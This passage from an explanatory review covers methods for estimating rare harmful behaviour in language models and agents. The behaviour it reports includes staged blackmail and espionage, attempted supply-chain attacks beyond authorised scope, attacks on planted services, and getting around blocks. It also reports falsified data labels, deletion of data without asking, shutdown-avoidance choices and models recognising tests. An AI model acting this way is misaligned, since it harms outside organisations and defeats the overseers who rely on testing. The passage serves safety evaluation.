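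Extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace up to the target. Two of the 41 estimates were well outside the factor of three, one about five times too high and the other about eight times too low. Importance sampling was more accurate where the substitute had reproduced nearly all the kinds of failure. But a tester can't know whether the substitute has done so without the direct count that these methods are meant to replace. A tester can still calculate both estimates from the same sample, and a large gap between them is a warning. Agreement is less conclusive, since both rely on failures that the substitute wrote.

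Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a substitute. Their method starts many answers, pauses them at set points, and uses signals inside the model to group them by how likely they seem to become harmful. Each group gets about the same number of places in the next round, so the method copies unfinished answers in small, risky groups and drops some from large, ordinary ones. The answers in each group split that group's original weight, which keeps the total correct.

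Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look risky. After the regrouping, 50 of the 100 places go to copies of those two, and each copy has a weight of .02/50 = .0004. If five of the copies end harmfully, the estimated rate is 5 × .0004, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average even if the method sorts the answers badly, but it is then less precise. The same samples also remain usable if the tester later changes the definition of harm, whereas a substitute made for the old definition may miss the new failures. However, if none of the 100 answers starts down a risky path, the method has no risky answers to copy.

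### One prompt, many wordings

To find out how much a prompt's wording changes its elicitation probability, Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 of the requests, without trying to make them more effective. The versions mostly kept the original meaning, though not always exactly. For example, the rewritten version of a request about a credit card dispute left out the original's mention of tricking the shop.

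Rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% in the worst of the 25 versions of the question. Users phrase the same question in many ways, so an estimate for one version cannot be applied to all of them.

They then checked the worst versions of 100 of the requests by directly sampling 100 answers to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst version. For Phi-4 it rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%. The increase also appeared in these new samples, so it was not just an accident of choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates. The increase overstates the effect of an ordinary rewording, because most users won't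 use the worst of 25 versions. Angell and colleagues also used the spread of rates across versions to estimate the risk from prompts they had not tested.

### An earlier attempt with random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had studied a narrower problem. For a given kind of prompt, such as a string of random Spanish words, they asked how often a model's most probable next token would be one particular token. Each prompt fully determined the output, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

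The experiments used tiny models with one, two or four layers. Running about 4.3 billion random prompts established the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate those rates from only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which here meant drawing prompts more likely to produce the target token and reweighting them, was the most accurate. Fitting a distribution to the values inside the model and extrapolating into its tail was less accurate, but still better than plain sampling.

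Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one failure. They gave the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate because the codes behave like random numbers. A failure that only a secret phrase triggers might be similarly hard to find.

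They acknowledged that their prompts of unrelated tokens and their one-token outputs were unrealistic. A developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but the behaviour people most fear probably involves long outputs or actions in the world.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a correction fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that can handle zeros and penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Their own method mostly did best when the score penalised both errors about equally. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older extrapolation method did best because it tended to guess too high. For a catastrophic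 act, a tester would probably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

### From short answers to agents

The judge's errors limit all of these methods. When the output is rare, false positives can easily outnumber real cases, so a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers cannot measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

A single mistake by the judge can also distort the estimate more in importance sampling than in counting. In the earlier worked example, the original refuses 99.99% of the time and the substitute 80% of the time, so a refusal has an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge marks one refusal among the 500 answers as harmful, that adds 1.25/500 = .0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true rate. People can catch many such errors by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights. Missed harmful answers are harder to find, and Angell and colleagues warn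 that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

Text length is a greater obstacle for AI agents. A text's weight is the product of one factor per token, and Yang and colleagues point out that small differences at each step accumulate. If the substitute makes each token of a harmful answer just 1% likelier than the original does, the weight is about 1/2.7 for an answer of 100 tokens but about 1/21,000 for one of 1,000 tokens. Harmful answers of different lengths can then differ in weight by a factor of thousands, and a few of them will dominate the estimate.

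An agent may write many thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands before it reaches the dangerous step. Importance sampling could in principle measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in a few hundred simulated runs, but only if the importance weights stayed manageable over the whole task. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and to conversations with a simulated user. They tested the method only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering, and Reichherzer and colleagues tested only short pieces of code.

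Importance sampling also requires the probability of every token, and Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to make their substitutes. Outside testers can get these for open models, but usually not for the most capable commercial ones, so the developers of those models would have to run the estimates. Yang and colleagues add that making a substitute may require examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to get for an act that almost never happens.

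Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only to send prompts and read the answers, so they could test two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. But they varied the prompt and used deterministic answers, so they measured the share of artificial prompts that triggered a behaviour. On the commercial models, that behaviour was excessively long answers. The results varied widely with how they generated the prompts, and they caution against treating the results as rates in real use.

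## Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

Importance sampling can measure how often a model misbehaves on one prompt. But a popular model receives billions of prompts, and its developer can test only a small fraction of that number. Since misbehaviour rates can vary by factors of millions between prompts, a few untested prompts may account for most of the harm.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate how bad those untested prompts will be. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method draws information even from a test without failures. One prompt may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion, although the model refuses both in a short test. A tester can use the highest of these probabilities to judge how close the model came to failing, and can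 base a forecast on how quickly they rise as the test grows.

### Three kinds of risk

Suppose a developer expects n prompts in deployment, each with its own elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It counts only prompts that produce the behaviour routinely.
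- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one instance of the behaviour if the model answers each prompt once. If the probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ greatly. If each of a million prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no prompt exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%, as calculated earlier. The worst-query risk is important when an attacker can find an effective prompt and reuse it, but the aggregate risk matters more for an act that would be disastrous if it happened once.

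### Extending a line through ten scores

Jones and colleagues forecast all three by estimating Q(n), the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a fair estimate of Q(100), but Q(100,000) lies beyond any level observed in the test.

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows a distribution from one of three families, Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The paper assumes the Gumbel family, partly by a loose analogy with how a language model's errors shrink during training. Far out in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises.

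The method has four steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). A probability of 1% becomes −1.53, and 50% becomes 0.37. Scores can take any value, so however far the line extends, it never implies a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all prompts that would score above each of them. With M test prompts, the estimate for the i-th highest score is i/(M + 1).
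4. Fit the line log S = a × score + b to the ten points by least squares, and extend it.

By definition, a share of 1/n of prompts scores above Q(n). Substituting this into the line gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in their formula, which seems to be a slip because it does not follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They also inferred the i/(M + 1) rule from a figure in the original paper, since its text does not state the rule.

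Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester measures 999 prompts, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.15%, 0.1%, 0.08%, 0.06%, 0.04%, 0.035% and 0.03%. The top prompt has a score of −1.53 and log S = log(1/1,000) = −6.91. The tenth has a score of −2.09 and log S = log(10/1,000) = −4.61. Least squares on all ten points gives a = −3.92 and b = −12.83. The tester can then calculate Q(n) and convert it back to a probability:

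| Prompts in deployment | log n | Forecast score Q(n) | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.21 | −0.92 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | −0.34 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.25 | 46% |

No prompt in the test produced the behaviour more than 1% of the time, but the forecast for a million prompts includes one that produces it nearly half the time. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. A probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, which corresponds to about one prompt in 1.6 million. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing probabilities at random from the test results and, for the rarest prompts, from the extended line. In this example, the aggregate risk for 10,000 prompts would be roughly 40%, even if the other 989 test prompts could never produce the behaviour.

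The forecast depends heavily on a few data points. If the top prompt's rate had been 3% and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 48% instead of 25%, and about one prompt in 120,000 would have been expected to exceed the 50% threshold. If a tester sampled the top prompt 100 times, the difference between these two cases would be one harmful answer or three, which could easily be chance.

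The worst prompt can also exceed Q(n). Each of the n prompts has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding it, so at least one will exceed even a perfect estimate of Q(n) about 63% of the time.

### Forecasting dangerous answers

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on questions about making or handling 10 chemical and 9 biological agents. For each agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a particular piece of dangerous information. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the answer's key word, then divided the rest into many small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts that simulated deployments.

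Sampling each of these prompts thousands of times would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers instead calculated the probability that a model would write one fixed sentence containing the answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two underlying models before safety training.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test set, using only the mean and standard deviation, and extrapolated from it. They call this the log-normal method. Because it forecasts the extremes from average behaviour, the comparison directly tests how well averages predict rare events. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

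| Forecast of dangerous answers | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically wrong by a factor of about 50 using the line through the ten highest scores and about 250 using the bell curve. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

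Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. It reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, but that figure covers only forecasts for 90,000 prompts made from 900. Across all the sizes Jones and colleagues tried, the figure was 72%. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A forecast of this kind is usually roughly right but occasionally gives no useful guidance, and the forecaster cannot tell which case applies.

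The absolute errors were all below 0.02, because even the worst prompts rarely produced the exact target sentence. For behaviour frequency, the researchers therefore switched to the probability of the key word after the model had already written the start of the sentence, which is much higher. They drew 1,000 random test sets for each substance and made forecasts only where a test set would not be expected to contain a prompt above the threshold. Averaging the forecasts roughly halved the error, but a developer would need many test sets to do this.

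Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts slightly reduced the line's error in forecasting behaviour frequency, from 0.84 to 0.76, but raised the bell curve's error from 3.31 to 4.04. The larger test measured typical prompts more precisely, but the bell curve's assumption about how quickly extreme values become rarer was still wrong.

To study aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, drawing some prompts more than once. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed.

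A model can express the same dangerous information in countless ways, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers containing the key word. A prompt with no such answers has no usable score, so they took 500 samples when fewer than ten prompts had produced any. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, far lower than before. (In plain probability, the error is given as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in an appendix.) Assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47. When no test prompt reached 50% but a deployment prompt did, the line's forecast was correctly above 50% three-quarters of the time.

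The error was lower partly because the task was easier. The simulated deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, so forecasts could be off by fewer orders of magnitude. An answer can also contain the key word without giving correct instructions.

### Power-seeking answers and automated attacks

The second set of experiments tested misaligned actions, meaning choices that serve the model's own power or survival against its operators' wishes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives to a model. They covered 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones of voice. Jones and colleagues combined these prompts with two-option questions. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying the model's own weights or other important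 information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose between analysing existing policies and writing new ones. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

For the worst system prompt, the line's average error was 0.05 in plain probability, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was much smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the model above 50%, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. On a measure combining the answers to ten questions, the two methods performed similarly. For behaviour frequency, the line's average error was 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the bell curve. The line underestimated the worst-query risk about 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the bell curve.

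Jones and colleagues acknowledged that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. The experiment varied the system prompt widely but limited each situation to a single question with two options, so it provides little evidence of how an agent would act when it reaches a dangerous opportunity after hours of work.

They also tested the method on a practical decision in automated red-teaming, in which one model writes prompts to make another misbehave. A tester with a fixed budget can buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer, better ones from an expensive model. In 63% of 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts identified the model that found the more effective prompt. Always choosing the model that was better more often would have been correct in 54%. When the two results differed by more than a factor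 of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time. These gains are modest, but a wrong choice wastes only some computing time, so errors matter less here than in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Forecasting without a line

Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast with their own estimates for individual prompts. Let F(t) be the share of tested prompts whose elicitation probability is at most t. If n new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds t is

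1 − F(t)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues randomly split the 7,725 prompts from their rewording experiment, which had 25 wordings of each request, into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). The formula accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

The random split made this easier than a real forecast. Because the test set contained 30% of the wordings, it included some wordings of nearly every request, so the deployment set consisted of new phrasings of requests the researchers had already tested. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Keeping all 25 wordings of each request on the same side of the split would have made the experiment harder and more informative.

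The formula also gives a forecast risk of exactly zero for any t above the highest tested probability, because F(t) is 1 there. To forecast worse prompts, a tester has to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues did. The two approaches could be combined, because Angell and colleagues' sampling method can measure the chance of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly had to use one handwritten sentence. Parulekar and Liu suggest their estimates could improve the forecasts in the same way.

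Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by searching for the extremes in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, create variations on them, and keep only variations whose results are at least as severe as the last cut-off. They repeat the process with a higher cut-off each time. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and half of the final prompts reach the target level, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The method requires a known procedure for generating prompts, so that the tester can create variations without distorting the probabilities, and no such procedure exists for the prompts that real users will write.

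### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum examined the method of Jones and colleagues mathematically and found three sources of error.

Ten scores are a small sample, so chance alone can tilt the line. The i/(M + 1) rule also tends to make the line too steep, which raises the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this bias for a tail that fits the straight-line assumption exactly. When the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast is the value to expect from a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. The bias grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues likewise observed in the red-teaming experiments that their forecasts were slightly too high, and increasingly so for longer forecasts. Reading the line at a slightly different point removes the average bias, but not the random error.

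The tail may also be curved. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Extreme value theory does not rule this out at practical sample sizes. For example, a bell curve belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail still bends visibly at the sizes of most tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tried several scores on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the forecasts were too high for some scores and too low for others.

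The most serious error arises when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works nearly every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a forecast based on them reflects only how ordinary prompts behave. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts give little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can recover the missing information.

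The method also did poorly on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical. But the results show that the method can't be trusted to err on the safe side, even though it overestimated the risk more often than not in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

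Jones and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which attackers who adapt to a model can easily violate. They also acknowledged testing forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would have required millions or billions of prompts. They expected the method to extend to such deployments with only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. Going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion in deployment covers six orders of magnitude, and each further order gives the trend more room to curve and adds more chances to meet kinds of prompt that the test missed.

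A tester can check part of this using prompts that have already been scored. With 100,000 scored prompts, for example, the tester can forecast the highest score from random subsets of 1,000 and compare the forecasts with the actual highest score. If these forecasts are wrong, there is little reason to trust a forecast for a billion prompts. If they are right, that is weaker evidence, because the test doesn't cover prompts rarer than one in 100,000.

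### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum then proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error.

The main language experiment was a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was told never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast on new passwords about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training, which only reduced the risk on the same prompts, improved the forecast less than sixfold. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely.

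One danger of this approach is that a model can also become predictable by becoming reliably bad. In a version without safeguards, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking changes that would raise a prompt's risk. They also checked whether the model had learned to leak the password later in its reply, where the training score would not detect it. In 8,064 sampled replies, a larger model leaked the password 388 times before training and never afterwards.

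The gains were smaller when training aimed to change the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. Training requires a deployment-sized set of scored prompts, including examples of the rare kinds. A developer who can't find any prompts of the dangerous kind can't use this method to make the model's response to them predictable.

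## Looking for situations the tests left out

Random sampling seldom turns up the rare situations in which a model is dangerous, so testers search for them or build them.

### The rate as a sum over situations

Suppose a tester sorts all the tasks a model will meet in use into kinds of situation. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of the tasks, and the model commits the harmful act with probability qᵢ when it arises, the overall rate is

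p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

Here is an example with invented numbers, for an AI agent that works on a company's computers:

| Situation | Share of tasks (w) | Chance of a harmful act in it (q) | Harmful acts per million tasks | Chance that 10,000 random tasks include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 100% |
| The system refuses one of the agent's commands | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | over 99.9% |
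| The agent finds a password that someone left in a file | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Deleting the backups would rescue a failing task | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |

The total is 2.1 harmful acts per million tasks. Nearly half of them come from the stray password and backup situations, which together make up about one task in 90,000. A test of 10,000 random tasks would show no harmful act about 98% of the time. It has about a 1% chance of including the backup situation, and about a 0.5% chance of showing the agent delete the backups. But over 10 million tasks, the company's agents will meet that situation about ten times and delete the backups about five times.

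A tester who thinks of the backup situation can build it and run the agent in it five times, which gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Random tasks would take about 7 million runs to give the same chance. Building situations helps much less with a rare act that could occur on almost any occasion, because no situation makes the act likely.

The sum also includes situations nobody has thought of. A tester can estimate their combined share with the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of kinds of task that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. If 50,000 real tasks include 200 kinds that appear only once, about 0.4% of future tasks will be of a kind the sample missed. The result depends on how finely the tester sorts the tasks, and it doesn't estimate q for the missing kinds.

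### Searching for failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) showed how much testing a search for failures can save. Its agents, far simpler than today's, either drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body on its feet. A typical agent of the second kind fell once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 attempts, more than the agent's training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

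Agents had failed much more often earlier in training, so the records from that period contained enough failures for a second program to learn which starting positions were risky. The researchers drew many random starting positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. This took 33 attempts instead of 110,000 for a typical standing agent, and 5 instead of 1,000 for a typical driving agent.

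They also tried rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures during training, which often found failures much faster than random testing. For one standing agent, however, none of the old positions still caused a fall, although the agent fell from others. A test built from a language model's past failures could mislead a developer in the same way, if the model has learned to handle those cases and little else.

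Searching for failures makes them look more common than they are. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, applied to starting positions instead of answers. They needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to estimate the standing agent's failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. Of 50 versions of that agent, 36 never fell in random testing, so those tests could not rank them. The search helped to choose between versions, and led to one that was more than three times as reliable.

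The correction was possible because the researchers knew exactly how the simulator drew its starting positions. When that isn't known, as with real users' prompts, a search can find failures but can't show how often they will occur in use. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the method isn't enough if the finished agent fails very differently from its earlier versions.

### Staging a conflict

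Testers of language models more often invent situations. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic put models from several companies into staged conflicts, where each model worked as an agent for a fictional employer and met an obstacle to its goals. Anthropic reported, in an account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to commit acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, but knew of no such case in real use at the time.

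An average over ordinary office tasks would have revealed almost none of this, because those tasks rarely present an agent with both a threat to its goals and the means to remove it. The experiments show that q is above zero in some situations, but not how often an employer will create such a situation.

Building scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, has one AI model test another. A researcher supplies a short description of a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of any commands the tested model runs. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. Judge models then score the transcripts.

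The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a version of Petri to study GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model stuck on a hacking exercise would attack outsiders to solve it. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target depends on. The researchers chose this question because agents under test had recently acted against real organisations, as in the case described in AISI's *Incident Report*.

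The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Each scenario gave the tested model an authorised hacking task and a list of the computers it was allowed to attack. The model appeared to have internet access, but everything was simulated. Most runs began with an invented summary of hours of failed attempts. Agents receive such summaries when their history becomes too long to keep, so the researchers could test behaviour late in a long task without running all of it. Judge models and human readers found no sign that the prompts encouraged an attack.

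GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code into an outside project in 29% of runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3% and describes the attacks as completed, but Souly and colleagues counted attempts even when the project's simulated maintainer blocked the code. Some runs ended with the model stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced more attempts. OpenAI's classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, were switched off.

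The ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early tests produced 26 attempts in 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, they saw 4 attempts in 49 runs. This reduced q from 52% to 8%, although the computers, the task and the earlier failures were the same. A tester who had used only the clearer instruction would have seen attempts about one-sixth as often.

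The simulation's replies to questions also mattered. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Testers commonly use such a reply for agents that work alone. When a person reads the question and says no, q may be different.

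### From a staged rate to a rate in use

The scenarios are contrived, and the percentages depend on which ones the testers chose. The 29.2% is an average over scenarios that a model wrote with guidance on what would provoke the behaviour. Adding a hundred dull scenarios would have lowered that average without changing GPT-6 Astra, so the figure can't be read as the share of real tasks in which GPT-6 Astra attacks somebody.

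Defenders of staged tests can say that the tests measure q, how often the act occurs in a given situation, and were never meant to measure w, how common that situation is. Suppose q is 29% and situations like AISI's make up one task in 100,000. They would then lead to about 3 attempted attacks per million tasks. If they make up one task in 10 million, the figure is about 3 per 100 million. The staged result is the same in both cases, so without some estimate of w it barely narrows down the rate in use. It is still useful, because a developer who knows that q is 29% has a reason to find out how common the situation is, change the instructions, or block the agent's internet access.

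Staged tests can also disagree about which model is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's own tests of the same two models. In one, OpenAI gave the model a hacking task that was very hard or impossible, planted a weakly protected service nearby, and recorded whether the model attacked it as a shortcut. The first three rows below come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the last comes from repeating ordinary work.

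| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted service during a hacking task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to attack an outside software project during a hacking task (Souly and colleagues) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tries to get around a warning or a block in office work (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Takes a seriously objectionable action in a repeated coding task (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |

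GPT-6 Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test of the planted service, but much more dangerous in AISI's test. In both, the model was failing at a hacking task and could attack something it had no permission to attack. The ranking reversed with the target and set-up, much as the manipulation rankings changed between a debate and a sales task. OpenAI built its test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its training penalises cheating on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut without learning to leave outsiders alone, but this is only a guess, since the two tests differ in many other ways. OpenAI cautions that its result of zero comes from two planted services and doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary.

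The repeated coding tasks supply some of the missing information about w because they come from real use, so situations appear in about the proportions in which employees create them. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitoring program flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor is right, Astra's count is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%.

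Like random testing, this method can miss very rare situations. By the rule of three, a kind of task absent from all 54,218 could still make up as many as one in 18,000 tasks. OpenAI also notes that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

Together, the two methods can give a bound that neither gives alone. Suppose a tester searched the 54,218 tasks and found none resembling AISI's scenarios. With w below one in 18,000 and q at 29%, such situations would cause at most about 16 attempted attacks per million tasks of this type. With the clearer instruction and q at 8%, the maximum would be between 4 and 5. These bounds are loose, and they assume that the model behaves the same way in real situations as in staged ones.

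A staged result can also go out of date when a more capable model arrives. The chance of a harmful act is the chance that the model tries it multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models were allowed to break into a well-defended simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Real networks may be harder, since no human defenders were watching and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, a situation that was harmless because one model lacked the ability to carry out the act may become dangerous with the next model.

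### When the stakes change the behaviour

All of this assumes that the staged situation and the real one differ only in random ways. Averaging cancels out random differences, but not a difference that depends on the stakes, because such a difference shifts behaviour in the same direction in every test.

Write a model's behaviour on one occasion as the sum of its tendency, an accident with variance 1, and a shift that depends on what is at stake. In a test nothing real is at stake, so every test run has the same shift. Call the gap between that shift and the real occasion's shift g. When a tester uses the average of k runs to estimate what the model will tend to do on the real occasion, the average squared error is

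1/k + g².

If g is 1, going from 10 runs to 1,000 cuts the first part from 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the second part at 1. The tester's estimate would be steadier but just as wrong. The bookkeeper in the first section is similar, because sole control of a fortune may bring a temptation that thirty years of handling smaller sums never did.

A tester can at least vary the stakes inside the simulation and see whether the behaviour changes. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did something like this with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm false labels would do, and the model falsified none. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have had false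 labels. Higher stakes seem to have improved the model's behaviour, at least when the prompt spelled them out. Raising the gain from misbehaving, rather than the harm, might not have the same effect.

In an AI test, the model may also notice that the stakes are not real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies showing that advanced models can tell test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use, and that larger open models do this better than smaller ones. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

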